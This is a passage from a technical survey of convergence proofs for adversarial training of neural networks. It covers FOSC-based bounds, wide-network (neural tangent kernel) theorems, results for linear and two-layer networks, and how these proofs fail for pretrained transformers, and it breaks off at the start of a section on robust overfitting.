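- **Strong concavity.** Within the allowed set around each training input, the loss curves downward in every direction at a rate of at least μ > 0. For any two allowed inputs a and b,

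$$L(\theta,a,y)\le L(\theta,b,y)+\nabla_xL(\theta,b,y)\cdot(a-b)-\frac{\mu}{2}\|a-b\|^2.$$

- **Bounded noise.** The gradient of the robust loss on a random batch differs from the gradient on the full training set by a variance of at most σ².

Suppose also that every attack reaches a FOSC of at most δ. Write Δ for the difference between the initial robust loss and its minimum, and let Λ = L_θθ + L_θx L_xθ/μ. After T updates with a suitable constant learning rate, and for large enough T,

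$$\frac1T\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\mathbb{E}\,\|\nabla R(\theta^t)\|^2\;\le\;4\sigma\sqrt{\frac{\Lambda\Delta}{T}}+\frac{2L_{\theta x}^2\,\delta}{\mu}.$$

The first term shrinks as training goes on, halving each time T quadruples. The second stays the same however long training runs. If L_θx = 10, μ = 1 and δ = 0.01, the second term is 2 × 100 × 0.01 = 2. Even after unlimited training, the theorem then guarantees only that the average squared length of the gradient is at most 2, which corresponds to a length of about 1.4.

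### How the proof works

Under strong concavity, every training example has a single worst alteration. This rules out the ties behind the counterexamples of Latorre and colleagues, so the robust loss has an ordinary gradient by Danskin's theorem. If the weights move by a distance r, the worst alteration moves by at most (L_xθ/μ)r. The gradient of the robust loss therefore changes by at most Λr. In Λ, the term L_θθ accounts for the change in the weights and the term L_θx L_xθ/μ for the change in the worst alteration.

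The proof next turns the FOSC into a distance. Let x̂ be the input that the attack found and x\* the worst one. Strong concavity implies

$$\mu\|\hat x-x^*\|^2\le \nabla_xL(\theta,\hat x,y)\cdot(x^*-\hat x)+\nabla_xL(\theta,x^*,y)\cdot(\hat x-x^*).$$

The first product is at most δ by the definition of the FOSC, and the second is at most zero because x\* is the maximum. The attack therefore ends within √(δ/μ) of the worst input, and the error in the gradient used for training is at most L_θx√(δ/μ). In the numerical example, these bounds are 0.1 and 1, respectively.

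With a learning rate η of at most 1/Λ, these two facts give a bound on the expected change in the robust loss at each update:

$$\mathbb{E}\big[R(\theta^{t+1})-R(\theta^t)\big]\le-\frac{\eta}{2}\|\nabla R(\theta^t)\|^2+\eta\,\frac{L_{\theta x}^2\delta}{\mu}+\Lambda\eta^2\sigma^2.$$

The robust loss falls on average as long as its squared gradient norm exceeds 2L_θx²δ/μ + 2Λησ². The first term is the floor, and the second is a noise term proportional to the learning rate η. Below that level, the error in the attack can cancel the progress. Summing the inequality over all T updates and choosing η proportional to 1/√T gives the theorem.

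This is the corrected argument. Wang and colleagues revised the paper online in April 2022 to fix bugs in the proof, and they credit Jiaojiao Fan with finding one. The revised paper still gives two versions of the bound. The floor above comes from the end of the proof, while the theorem in the main text has a floor half as large, L_θx²δ/μ. Keeping a factor that the proof rounds up gives the smaller floor, but it also makes the shrinking term twice as large as the one printed in the theorem. The difference is too small to affect what the theorem implies for real networks, which depends on its assumptions.

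### Strong concavity fails for ReLU networks

As long as no ReLU unit switches on or off, every class score f_j is a linear function of the input plus a constant. The inputs that share one pattern of on and off units form a linear region. Cross-entropy is

$$\ln\Big(\sum_j e^{f_j}\Big)-f_y,$$

which is convex in the scores and therefore convex in the input within each linear region.

A function cannot be both convex and strongly concave on the same region. For any two distinct points a and b in the region, convexity puts the loss at their midpoint at or below the average of the losses at a and b, while strong concavity puts it above that average by at least μ‖a − b‖²/8. A network has finitely many linear regions, so every allowed set with ε > 0 contains two distinct points from the same region, and the contradiction arises there. The assumption therefore fails for every ReLU network with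 cross-entropy, at every training input and every radius. It also fails with max-pooling, which is piecewise linear too, and with batch normalization once its averages are fixed.

Reducing ε does not help make the inner maximization concave either. Wang and colleagues suggest that it becomes more concave as the allowed set shrinks, but for a ReLU network, a small enough set around a typical input lies within a single linear region, where the loss is convex.

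They justify the assumption by citing work on distributionally robust optimization, including a 2018 paper by Sinha, Namkoong and Duchi. In that approach, the attacker maximizes the loss minus a penalty of (γ/2)‖δ_i‖², where δ_i is the change to the input. If the loss curves upward at a rate of at most H, a penalty with γ > H makes this difference strongly concave, with μ = γ − H. But training with the penalty no longer minimizes the robust loss R(θ). The approach also needs a smooth network, because no quadratic penalty can remove an upward kink such as the one in |x| at zero.

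The assumption also looks unrealistic because Mądry and colleagues found that restarted PGD runs end about as far apart as random points in the allowed set. For a CIFAR-10 image with 3,072 pixel values and ε = 8/255, two random alterations are typically about 1.4 apart. Under strong concavity, two attacks that both reach a FOSC of δ must end within 2√(δ/μ) of each other. A separation of 1.4 then requires δ/μ to be at least 0.5, so the floor is at least L_θx². With L_θx = 10, it would be at least 100 instead of 2.

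The smoothness assumption also fails at the kinks of a ReLU network. Wang and colleagues say that research showing very wide networks are "semi-smooth" helps to justify it. *Robust Deep Learning as Optimal Control* (Seidman, Fazlyab and colleagues, 2020) makes nearly the same assumption and states that it excludes ReLU, though it allows smoother units such as tanh.

### One error level for a changing attack

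The theorem uses a single δ for the whole of training. Dynamic training starts with attacks that stop at a FOSC of up to 0.5, so δ must be at least 0.5 to cover the full schedule. With L_θx = 10 and μ = 1 as before, the floor is then 100.

The proof bounds each update separately, so δ can be replaced by its average over training. On the CIFAR-10 schedule, the threshold averages about 0.21, which lowers the floor to about 42. One could also apply the theorem only to the last 20 epochs, when the threshold is zero.

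Both repairs assume that every attack reaches its threshold, but the algorithm stops after ten steps whether or not it has. Wang and colleagues report that late in dynamic training, just over 40% of the training examples had a FOSC between 0 and 0.1. Many were therefore well above the threshold of zero. Without a further argument, limiting the number of steps does not guarantee the limit on the FOSC that the theorem needs.

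The theorem's floor is lowest when δ is small from the first update on, which implies using strong attacks throughout. But in the experiments, weak early attacks led to more robust networks. If that advantage is real, it must come from something the bound doesn't cover, such as which solution training reaches or how well that solution works on new data.

### A small gradient can go with a high loss

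If all the assumptions hold and the floor is negligible, the theorem implies that the squared gradient norm of the robust loss is small on average over the T updates. Some of the weights visited during training are therefore close to stationary, but the final weights, which people use, may not be.

The gradient can also be small when the loss is high. For example, a ReLU classifier for ten equally common classes with all its weights set to zero gives every class a probability of 0.1 whatever the input. Its robust loss is ln 10, or about 2.30, and its accuracy is 10%, no better than chance. The gradient with respect to the weights is exactly zero. No attack can change the output, so the FOSC is also zero for every alteration. This classifier would meet both of the theorem's criteria for success, though it does not satisfy strong concavity, because its loss is flat in the input. Mądry and colleagues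 saw small networks trained against PGD make constant predictions, so training can end in a similar state.

The theorem also covers only the training set. Haldar and Song (2023), in *On Neural Network Approximation of Ideal Adversarial Attack*, study how the adversarial loss behaves as the number of training examples grows. They replace PGD with a second neural network that learns to produce alterations, and treat training as a game between the two networks. They also call their result convergence, but their rate describes the effect of more data, not more training steps, so it cannot show that a stationary point reached by training is a good solution.

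### Later theorems that keep strong concavity

Seidman and colleagues analyzed a faster form of adversarial training called YOPO ("you only propagate once"). An ordinary PGD step computes a gradient through the whole network. YOPO does this m times per attack, and after each full computation it takes n cheap steps that recompute only the first layer's part of the gradient and leave the rest frozen. Their bound has the same shrinking term as that of Wang and colleagues, but in place of an assumed δ it has an error computed from m and n:

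$$\mathcal{E}(m,n)=a\Big(1-\frac{\mu}{L_{xx}}\Big)^{mn+1}+b\,(n-1)^2,$$

where L_xx limits how fast the input gradient changes with the input, and a and b do not depend on m or n. The first term falls as the attack takes more steps in total. The second rises with n because the frozen part of the gradient becomes out of date. Beyond some point, extra cheap steps should therefore make the network less robust. Seidman and colleagues trained networks on MNIST for ten epochs with m = 5 and m = 10, and in both cases robust accuracy dropped quickly once n was too large.

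The formula links the attack's settings to its error, which Wang and colleagues did not do, but it also assumes that the worst alteration lies strictly inside the allowed set. Seidman and colleagues measure the attack's error by the length of the input gradient, which is small at the worst alteration only under that assumption. At a corner, as in the example with gradient (2, −1), the gradient can stay large even though the attack is finished. The FOSC handles this case correctly. A lemma in Seidman and colleagues' proof has δ where its steps give √δ, which affects the constants but not the predicted trade-off between m and n.

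Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2022), in *Distributed Adversarial Training to Robustify Deep Neural Networks at Scale*, extended the analysis to training spread over M machines. Each machine attacks its own examples and sends its gradient to the others, rounded to b bits per number to save communication. With at least B examples per machine, d weights and an attack error of e, they bound the average squared gradient by a constant multiple of

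$$\frac{1}{\sqrt T}+\frac{\sigma}{\sqrt{MB}}+\min\Big\{\frac{d}{4^b},\frac{\sqrt d}{2^b}\Big\}+e.$$

Adding machines reduces the noise from random batches but not the error from a weak attack. Zhang and colleagues also measure e by the length of the input gradient, and say they assume strong concavity to keep the analysis tractable.

Their experiments trained a ResNet-50 network on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, with ε = 2/255. Standard adversarial training on six processors reached 62.70% accuracy on unaltered images and 37.46% under AutoAttack, and took 6,022 seconds per epoch. The distributed version on 36 processors reached 63.75% and 36.04%, and took 1,960 seconds per epoch. When it did not use a separate learning rate for each layer, its accuracy under AutoAttack fell to 30.98%. The comparison between the standard and full distributed versions shows that adversarial training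 can run on many machines with little loss of robustness. It does not test the theorem, because ResNet-50 uses ReLU units and the experiments did not measure the gradient of the robust loss.

### Later theorems that do without it

*Towards Understanding the Dynamics of the First-Order Adversaries* (Deng, He and colleagues, 2020) analyzes the attack without assuming concavity. The network has one hidden layer of softplus units (a smooth version of ReLU) and a squared loss. Its weights are random, as at the start of training, and the attacker may move the input by a small Euclidean distance. With high probability, gradient ascent with step size α gets within a distance of order √α of a local maximum in on the order of 1/α² steps. The proof shows that the gradient does not vanish inside the allowed ball and that the attack does not get stuck at saddle points on the ball's surface.

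Deng and colleagues thus prove that a gradient attack makes steady progress, which Wang and colleagues had to assume. But the local maximum need not be the worst alteration, and the result covers only random weights. The hidden layer must also be at least on the order of d^{5/2} units wide for inputs with d entries, which is about 500 million units for a CIFAR-10 image, up to a constant factor. Deng and colleagues also find that the maxima lie on the surface of the ball, which is a reason not to measure the attack's error by the length of the gradient.

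A different approach is to sample alterations from across the whole allowed set and take the highest loss in the sample. Luo, Liu and colleagues (2026) improve on this in *A sequential smoothing majorant stochastic approximation method for nonconvex–nonconcave minimax problems*. Around each sampled alteration, they use the gradient and a limit on the curvature to construct a quadratic function that never exceeds the true loss. The peak of this function gives a better estimate of how high the loss can go nearby. If every allowed alteration lies within β of a sampled one, their estimate of the maximum is too low by at most a constant times β², whereas plain sampling has an error proportional to β.

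Their algorithm reaches an approximate Clarke stationary point of the sampled problem. Clarke stationarity extends stationarity to functions with kinks by requiring only that some weighted average of the nearby gradients is zero, as at the kink of |θ|. The method therefore allows several alterations to tie for worst, which strong concavity rules out. The obstacle is the number of samples, which grows by a factor of roughly 2^d in d dimensions each time β is halved. For a CIFAR-10 image, d is 3072, and 2^3072 has 925 digits. Luo and colleagues tested the method on a toy problem and on logistic regression with two small datasets, where it gave lower average robust test losses than plain sampling. Their version of adversarial training applies one shared alteration to all the inputs, whereas the robust loss allows a different one for each.

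For logistic regression, the attacker's problem has an exact solution. Feng and Paudice (2026), in *Adversarial Training with Large Step Sizes*, studied gradient descent on the resulting loss,

$$R(w)=\sum_i\ln\Big(1+e^{-y_i\,w\cdot x_i+\varepsilon\|w\|_1}\Big),$$

for data that a linear classifier can separate even under attack. Strong concavity fails here too, because the loss is convex in the input, but with an exact attack the proof does not need it. Feng and Paudice prove that for any constant learning rate, the direction of the weights converges to the one that separates the attacked data by the widest margin. An earlier result required learning rates that were exponentially small in the dimension.

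Convergence can be very slow. In one of their examples, with two data points, the distance from the limiting direction shrinks like ln ln t / ln t, which is still about 0.19 after a million steps. On any one dataset, the robust loss falls roughly as 1/t. But for any radius and any number of steps, there is a dataset on which the loss still exceeds its minimum by at least a constant that depends only on the radius. The loss also rises at infinitely many steps, probably because ‖w‖₁ has a kink wherever a weight is zero, so a constant step can keep jumping across it, much as the weights changed sign in the linear game of Balcan and colleagues. The theorem of Wang and colleagues avoids this by assuming a robust loss without kinks and a learning rate of at most 1/Λ.

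Feng and Paudice also trained neural networks and tracked the sharpness, which is the largest curvature of the loss in the weights with the adversarial examples held fixed. In ordinary training with learning rate η, sharpness tends to settle around 2/η, the highest curvature at which gradient descent is stable on a quadratic function. In adversarial training, it rose at first and then fell well below that level. This suggests the updates are small enough for the curvature of the loss at fixed examples. Sharpness does not measure the other part of Λ, which comes from the attack changing as the weights change.

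Of these optimization results, only the one for logistic regression shows that training brings the robust loss to its minimum. It applies to a linear classifier, whose robust loss is convex in the weights, so any point where no direction lowers the loss is a global minimum. A neural network's robust loss is not convex, so proving that training makes it small requires a different kind of argument.

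## Proofs that very wide networks reach low robust training loss

If a network's output were linear in its weights, its cross-entropy loss would be convex in them. The robust loss, as a maximum of convex functions, would also be convex, so gradient methods could reach its minimum as they do for logistic regression. A very wide network is nearly linear in its weights as long as they stay near their random starting values. *Convergence of Adversarial Training in Overparametrized Neural Networks* (Gao, Cai and colleagues, 2019) uses this to prove that adversarial training brings the loss under the training attack close to the lowest robust loss achievable with weights near their starting values. The theorem holds for every attack, even a useless one, so how much robustness it implies depends on the attack.

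### Why a wide network is almost linear in its weights

Take a network with one hidden layer of m units,

$$f(\theta,x)=\frac{1}{\sqrt m}\sum_{r=1}^{m}a_r\,\sigma(w_r\cdot x),$$

where the input x has length one, σ is a smooth activation function whose slope is at most 1, and each a_r stays fixed at +1 or −1. Training changes only the vectors w_r, which start at random values and together make up θ.

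Suppose training moves θ by a total distance ρ, spread evenly over the units, so that each w_r moves by ρ/√m. To first order, each unit changes the output by at most ρ/m, so all m units together can change it by up to ρ. The curvature of σ has a much smaller effect. If the slope of σ changes at a rate of at most 1, the linear approximation is off by at most ρ²/(2√m). For ρ = 10, this bound is 0.5 with ten thousand units and 0.05 with a million.

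Near its starting weights θ₀, the network is therefore close to

$$f(\theta_0,x)+\nabla_\theta f(\theta_0,x)\cdot(\theta-\theta_0),$$

which is linear in θ but still nonlinear in x. A gradient step on one example x changes the output at another input x′ in proportion to the inner product of the two gradients, ∇f(θ₀, x)·∇f(θ₀, x′). As the width grows, this product approaches a fixed function, the neural tangent kernel:

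$$K(x,x')=(x\cdot x')\;\mathbb{E}_w\big[\sigma'(w\cdot x)\,\sigma'(w\cdot x')\big].$$

The average is over one unit's random initial weights. The kernel does not change during training, so it determines which functions the network can learn in this regime.

A ReLU unit's slope changes abruptly when the unit switches on or off, but is constant otherwise. Small weight changes can switch only units whose input was already close to zero, and these are a small share of a wide layer. The approximation therefore still improves with width, though more slowly than with smooth activations.

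### The theorem of Gao and colleagues

The network has H trained layers of m ReLU units each. The weights in its first and last layers stay at their random starting values, and its output is a single number. The loss must be convex in that output and have a bounded slope, conditions that cross-entropy meets. All inputs, both original and altered, are vectors of length one.

After each gradient step, the algorithm projects the weights back into a region around the start, where no layer's weight matrix has moved by more than ρ/√m. Let θ\* be the weights with the lowest robust loss in this region, let τ be the tolerated error, and let d be the number of entries in an input. Leaving out constants, Theorem 4.1 of Gao and colleagues requires

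- a width m of at least ρ⁹H¹⁶/τ⁷ and at least d²,
- a learning rate η of at most τ/(mH²),
- ρ²/(mτη) training steps, which is ρ²H²/τ² at the highest allowed learning rate.

With high probability over the random start, some step t then satisfies

$$L_A(\theta_t)\le R(\theta^*)+\tau,$$

where L_A is the training-attack loss for the attack A used in training.

### The attack as an opponent who chooses losses

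The proof treats training as a repeated game from online learning, a field that studies decisions made in a changing and possibly hostile environment. In each round, the attack uses the current weights θ_t to choose the altered inputs, which define that round's loss function L_t. The learner incurs the training-attack loss L_t(θ_t), then takes one gradient step on L_t.

The proof follows the distance between the current weights and θ\*. Expanding the square of that distance after one step gives

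$$\|\theta_{t+1}-\theta^*\|^2\le\|\theta_t-\theta^*\|^2+2\eta\,\nabla L_t(\theta_t)\cdot(\theta^*-\theta_t)+\eta^2G^2,$$

where G is the largest possible gradient length. The projection can only bring the weights closer to θ\*, which lies inside the region. If L_t were convex, the inner product would be at most L_t(θ\*) − L_t(θ_t). Near-linearity makes this true up to a small error e.

The attack chose its alterations to hurt θ_t. They cannot hurt θ\* more than its own worst alterations do, so L_t(θ\*) is at most R(θ\*). Whenever the training-attack loss exceeds R(θ\*) by more than e + ηG²/2, the step moves the weights closer to θ\*. This cannot go on forever because a distance cannot fall below zero. Adding up all T rounds gives

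$$\frac1T\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}L_A(\theta_t)\le R(\theta^*)+\frac{\|\theta_0-\theta^*\|^2}{2\eta T}+e+\frac{\eta G^2}{2}.$$

More steps shrink the first error term, more width shrinks e, and a lower learning rate shrinks the last term. For deep ReLU networks, e is of order m^(−1/6)ρ^(4/3)H^(5/2), times a logarithmic factor. Ignoring that factor, e falls below τ when the width m exceeds about ρ⁸H¹⁵/τ⁶. The extra powers in the theorem's width requirement are enough to cover the logarithmic factor.

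Convergence proofs for ordinary training need near-linearity only at the n training inputs. In adversarial training, the attack can choose any allowed input, so Gao and colleagues prove near-linearity over the whole unit sphere at once. They cover the sphere with a finite grid and treat the gap between an input and the nearest grid point as a small change to the weights of the first trained layer.

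The argument holds even if the attack is weak or changes discontinuously with the weights. It also holds when several alterations tie for worst, a case in which the 2017 corollary fails. A step may raise the robust loss and still bring the weights closer to θ\*.

### What the theorem promises

If the attack always finds the worst alteration, the training-attack loss equals the robust loss, so training gets within τ of the best robust loss in the region. With a weaker attack, the robust loss can be much higher than the bound.

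Gao and colleagues' definition of an attack includes the identity map, which returns every input unchanged. With this attack, adversarial training is ordinary training, and the theorem implies only that the loss on unaltered inputs gets about as low as R(θ\*). The definition also includes an attack that returns the same altered inputs whatever the weights are, which amounts to training on a fixed batch of adversarial examples. Mądry and colleagues found, using the one-step attack, that training against a weak attack can leave a network defenseless against PGD.

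Gao and colleagues write that the theorem guarantees that PGD cannot successfully attack a network trained against PGD. That follows only if R(θ\*) is low, and only for the same version of PGD applied to the training examples.

The restriction to the best step is minor, because a developer can track the training-attack loss during training and keep the weights from the step where it was lowest. The restriction to training examples matters more, especially since long adversarial training can reduce robustness on new data while the training loss keeps falling.

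### Does a robust network exist near the start?

Theorem 4.1 is of little use if every network in the region has a high robust loss, so Gao and colleagues separately prove, using two-layer networks, that the region contains a robust one. With a smooth activation function, training such networks also needs no projection, and the convergence theorem for them requires a width of only about ρ⁴/τ², so halving the tolerated error τ quadruples the required width.

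The general existence theorem assumes that, for any given tolerance, some function built from the neural tangent kernel fits the labels to within that tolerance at every allowed alteration of every training input. A network with enough random hidden units can then approximate this function without its weights moving far from their starting values. The distance ρ they must move depends on the data, the threat model and the tolerance, but not on the width. A referee for NeurIPS, which published the paper in 2019, objected that the kernel is too complex to tell whether the assumption is likely to hold.

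For one activation function, the square of ReLU, Gao and colleagues drop this assumption. They require instead that the allowed sets around examples with different labels do not overlap, even after reflecting one of them through the origin. A smooth function can then take the right value on each set, and the kernel can represent it. But the width must be of order

$$\Big(\frac1\tau\Big)^{d+1}\ln\frac1\tau.$$

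The exponent comes from requiring the network to be accurate at every point on the sphere. The underlying approximation theorem controls only the average squared error over the sphere, and an attacker can look for a narrow spike where the error is large. If a function with limited slope is off by τ at one point, it must be off by a similar amount on a patch whose radius is proportional to τ. On the (d−1)-dimensional surface of the sphere, that patch adds about τ² × τ^(d−1) = τ^(d+1) to the average. Ruling out every such spike requires an average squared error below this value. For CIFAR-10 images (d = 3072) and τ = 0.1, the width would be more than 10³⁰⁷³.

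### Fitting data robustly takes more capacity

Gao and colleagues also prove a lower bound on the VC dimension of a class of classifiers, which is the largest number of points that the class can label in every possible way. Take any n points far enough apart that balls of a fixed radius around them don't overlap, and suppose the class can fit any labels on these points robustly, giving the right label throughout each ball. Then its VC dimension is at least of order nd. Fitting the points without robustness requires a VC dimension of only about n, and some networks with a VC dimension of order n ln n can do it.

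The proof uses n/2 tight clusters of d points each, with the points in a cluster offset along the d coordinate axes. For any labeling, a hyperplane separates the positive points in a cluster from the negative ones, so one ball can contain all the cluster's positive points and another, on the other side of the hyperplane, all its negative ones. This gives n balls in total. Since the class can robustly fit any n balls, it can label all nd/2 points in any way.

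For 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10 size, nd/2 is about 77 million. CIFAR-10 itself may need less capacity, because the bound applies to a class that can handle every arrangement of points and every set of labels. The bound also constrains width only indirectly, since a network can gain capacity from depth too. It is consistent with the results of Mądry and colleagues, whose small networks trained against PGD gave the same answer for every input.

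### Polynomial width for well-separated data

Zhang, Plevrakis and colleagues (2020), in *Over-parameterized Adversarial Training*, removed the exponential dependence on dimension for two-layer ReLU networks, with no projection step. They assume that every two training inputs are at least a distance s apart and that the attacker can move an input by at most ε, in ordinary Euclidean distance. Their bound depends on

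$$\gamma=s(s-2\varepsilon),$$

which must be positive. The required width is polynomial in d and in (n/τ)^(1/γ), so it is polynomial in the dimension, the number of examples and 1/τ if γ is fixed. It remains exponential in 1/γ.

The online-learning half of the proof is much the same as before. The new part shows that a robust network exists near the starting weights. For each training input x_i, Zhang and colleagues want a function that is 1 at every point the attacker can move x_i to, and 0 at every point the attacker can move any other training input to. For vectors of length one, the distance between x and x_i depends only on the inner product x_i·x. The function must be 1 when this product is at least 1 − ε²/2, and 0 when it is at most 1 − (s − ε)²/2. Between these thresholds, which are γ/2 apart, the function may take any value.

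The construction has three stages:

1. Replace the step function with a polynomial q that is accurate outside the gap. A narrower gap requires a higher degree, and a degree of (24/γ) ln(48n/τ) is enough.
2. Add up the polynomials, weighted by the labels, to get f\*(x) = Σ y_i q(x_i·x). At any allowed alteration of x_j, the j-th term is close to y_j and the others are close to zero.
3. Reproduce f\* with a wide ReLU network whose weights stay near their starting values.

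For the third stage, let w_r⁰ and b_r⁰ be the starting weights and bias of unit r, and let Δw_r be the change to its weights. Zhang and colleagues freeze each unit's on-off pattern at the start, which gives the simplified network

$$g(x)=\sum_{r=1}^{m}a_r\,(\Delta w_r\cdot x)\;\mathbf 1\{w_r^0\cdot x+b_r^0\ge0\}.$$

Each term is active on one side of a random boundary. With infinitely many such terms, small, well-chosen changes Δw_r can add up to any polynomial in x_i·x, and a large finite number of terms can approximate it closely. Few units switch on or off when the weights move only slightly, so the real network stays close to g.

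The approximation has to hold at every input the attacker could choose. Zhang and colleagues show that it fails at any one input with probability at most about exp(−m^(1/3)), and a fine enough grid on the sphere has about exp(d ln m) points, both up to constants in the exponent. If the width m is polynomial in d, the approximation is therefore unlikely to fail at any of the grid points. The weaker probability bounds from work on ordinary training would have required exponential width.

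The separation assumption applies to all pairs of training examples, including pairs with the same label, so near-duplicates violate it. Zhang and colleagues measured the distance from each of 500 random CIFAR-10 images to its nearest neighbor and concluded that probably only a very small fraction are too close to another image. One can leave those images out of the training set and count them as errors.

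Even in a favorable case, the polynomial width bound is too large to be practical. Zhang and colleagues take 1/20 as a typical upper limit on ε, and random inputs in their setting are about 1.22 apart, so γ is about 1.38. With 50,000 examples and τ = 0.1, the polynomial q has degree up to 296. The proof allows coefficients of order 2^(6 × 296), or about 10⁵³⁵, and the width bound grows with them.

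### A sufficient width is not a necessary one

Theorem 4.1 also requires an enormous width. Halving the tolerated error τ multiplies the term ρ⁹H¹⁶/τ⁷ by 2⁷ = 128. With 12 layers, the depth factor H¹⁶ alone is about 1.8 × 10¹⁷. Setting ρ to 1, τ to 0.1 and all constants to 1 then gives a width of about 1.8 × 10²⁴. The other requirement, d², is about 9.4 million for a CIFAR-10 image, and even a single layer 9.4 million units wide would have about 9 × 10¹³ weights.

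These widths are large enough for this method of proof, which needs the network to stay almost linear throughout training, but they are not estimates of how wide a network has to be. A narrower network may change the features it computes and still reach a low training-attack loss. Xiao and colleagues report that practical networks do fit the adversarial examples made from their training images.

Gao and colleagues concede that adding layers can only worsen their bound. A second NeurIPS referee, who reviewed an earlier version in which the required width grew exponentially with depth, called this counter-intuitive because depth should at least sometimes help. The published version improves the growth to the 16th power of depth, but extra layers still never improve the bound.

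### From training examples to new data

Li and Telgarsky (2023), in *On Achieving Optimal Adversarial Test Error*, extend the near-initialization approach to new data. They train a two-layer ReLU network against an attack that always finds the worst alteration, and stop early to keep the weights near their initial values. They bound the network's robust loss on the training set by that of any nearby comparison network. They also bound the gap between robust loss on the training set and on new data, and this bound shrinks as the weights stay closer to their initial values and as the number of examples grows. Together, the two bounds show that training can bring the robust loss on new data arbitrarily close to the lowest value any function can achieve, even when the labels are noisy.

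To get a bound on errors from this, we must adjust the classifier's threshold. Suppose two inputs have random labels and the attacker can turn either into the other. A network that outputs a tiny positive number at one and a tiny negative number at the other has an almost optimal loss, yet the attacker can make it wrong every time. Moving the threshold slightly makes the network give both inputs the same answer, which lowers the error to one half, the best possible. Li and Telgarsky prove that, with the best threshold and logistic loss, the excess robust error is at most about 1.22 times the square root of the excess loss. An excess loss of 0.01 allows up to about 12 percentage points of extra error.

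Li and Telgarsky also write that Gao and colleagues' result cannot handle alterations of constant size as the width grows. Theorem 4.1 has no such limit, because its near-linearity bound covers the whole unit sphere. The theorem lacks an exact attack and any bound for new data.

### Linear classifiers

A linear classifier needs no minimum width, because its output is exactly linear in its weights and the worst alteration has a formula. *Provable Robustness of Adversarial Training for Learning Halfspaces with Noise* (Zou, Frei and Gu, 2021) proves that gradient descent gets within τ of the robust training loss of any comparison classifier w\*. For Euclidean attacks and inputs of length at most one, a learning rate of τ/16 and 16‖w₀ − w\*‖²/τ² steps are enough. If the starting weights w₀ are at distance 5 from w\* and τ = 0.1, this is 40,000 steps.

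When data is separable, many linear classifiers fit the training set. *Inductive Bias of Gradient Descent based Adversarial Training on Separable Data* (2019) studies which of them adversarial training favors. Zou and colleagues credit two earlier papers with guarantees of robustness on new data when a linear classifier separates the classes by a fixed margin. Their own result allows noisy labels but assumes well-behaved inputs, such as Gaussian ones. Under Euclidean attacks, the trained classifier's robust error is at most the square root of the best linear classifier's robust error, up to constant and logarithmic factors. If the best linear classifier has a robust error of 1%, the bound is on the order of 10%.

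### Homogeneous networks and exact optimization

A network is homogeneous if multiplying all its weights by a positive number c multiplies its output by a fixed power of c. Deep ReLU networks without bias terms have this property. *Implicit Bias in Leaky ReLU Networks Trained on High-Dimensional Data* (2022) starts from a result about training such networks on ordinary inputs with infinitesimally small steps. Once the network fits the training data, the direction of its weights converges to a point that meets the first-order conditions for

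$$\min_W\tfrac12\|W\|^2\quad\text{subject to}\quad y_i f(x_i;W)\ge1\ \text{for all } i.$$

This problem is to find the smallest weights that classify every example with a margin of at least 1. The result holds at any width, but it assumes that training has already fitted the data, which is what Gao and colleagues set out to prove. Even when the output margin is large, an attacker may only need to move the input slightly, because the output may change quickly with the input.

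For two-layer ReLU networks, Bai, Gautam and Sojoudi (2022), in *Efficient Global Optimization of Two-layer ReLU Networks*, replace gradient descent on the weights with a convex optimization problem. The proofs above use width to keep the on-off patterns nearly constant, whereas this problem has a separate set of variables for every pattern the training data allow, so its solution is a global optimum. They extend the method to adversarial training. The number of patterns grows exponentially with the rank of the data, which for images can be as high as the number of pixel values, so in practice they use a random sample of patterns.

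### Two-layer networks of any width

Mianjy and Arora, in *Robustness Guarantees for Adversarially Trained Neural Networks*, prove a guarantee on new data for two-layer networks of any width. The networks use leaky ReLUs, which multiply negative inputs by a slope α between 0 and 1 instead of setting them to zero. The guarantee requires that a linear classifier separate the two classes by a margin Γ larger than ε, the limit on the Euclidean size of the attacker's perturbation.

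They also analyze the PGD attack itself, after changing the loss it maximizes. Let z be the network's output times the correct label, which is positive when the answer is right. The attack maximizes −ln(1 + e^z) instead of the usual ln(1 + e^(−z)). Both losses fall as z rises, so the worst alteration is the same, but their slopes differ. At z = 10, where the network is confidently right, the slope is about −0.00005 for the usual loss and almost −1 for the new one, so the attack keeps a strong gradient where gradient masking would otherwise stall it.

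Training needs on the order of 1/((Γ − ε)²τ²) updates to reach an error of order τ. This bound grows without limit as the attacker's reach ε approaches the margin Γ.

The guarantee covers only attacks that make the network wrong by at least an amount β, measured after scaling the hidden weights to a total length of one. If κ is the size of each output weight, the theorem requires

$$\beta\ge 2\varepsilon(1-\alpha)\kappa\sqrt m.$$

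This condition is restrictive when the slope α is one half or less. An alteration of size ε can change the scaled output by at most εκ√m, and for these slopes β is at least that large, so no allowed attack can push a correctly classified input past the threshold. The guarantee then counts only inputs that the network already gets wrong without an attack. Leaky ReLUs often use a slope of about 0.01, well below one half. Mianjy and Arora note that they can make β as small as they like by choosing a smaller κ, but this shrinks the network's output by the same factor, so the problem remains. When α = 1, the network is linear, the condition disappears, and the guarantee covers every allowed attack.

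Wang, Zhang and Arora show in *Benign Overfitting in Adversarial Training of Neural Networks* that, under an assumption about the data distribution, adversarially trained networks that fit their training data exactly can still resist attacks on new data.

### Which steps fail for a pretrained transformer

The online-learning argument does not fail merely because text is discrete, since Gao and colleagues allow any set of alterations, including a finite list of word substitutions, and any rule for choosing among them. If the embeddings stay fixed and each text is represented by a vector of length one, the inequality L_t(θ\*) ≤ R(θ\*) holds as it does for images.

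The proof's near-linearity step does not apply to pretrained transformers. It relies on independent random starting weights to show that signals keep a moderate size from layer to layer and that few units are close to switching on or off. Pretrained weights are neither independent nor random in this sense. The lemmas also cover only fully connected ReLU layers, whereas a transformer's attention layers multiply weight matrices together and pass the result through a softmax, which turns scores into proportions. One could linearize a transformer around its pretrained weights, but a new proof would have to bound the error over all allowed texts.

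The existence proofs fail for the same reason, because they build the robust network out of random hidden units. They also require the allowed sets around differently labeled examples to be separated. A suitable list of synonyms might satisfy this condition for a text classifier. In jailbreaks, an attacker can usually replace any prompt with any other, so all the allowed sets are identical and no classifier can give two of them different labels.

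A proof that overcame these problems would still bound only the loss on texts that the training attack finds. That loss may be far below the robust loss, because searching over tokens is hard.

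## Robust overfitting: when more adversarial training makes a model less robust

Adversarial training can bring the loss on attacked training examples very low, both in the wide-network theorems and in practice. If training then continues, the network usually becomes less robust on new images. Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020), in *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning*, showed how large and widespread this decline is and called it robust overfitting. Stopping early avoids most of it. Several mathematical accounts explain part of the decline, but none predicts when it will start or how far it will go.

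### The decline, and what early stopping recovers

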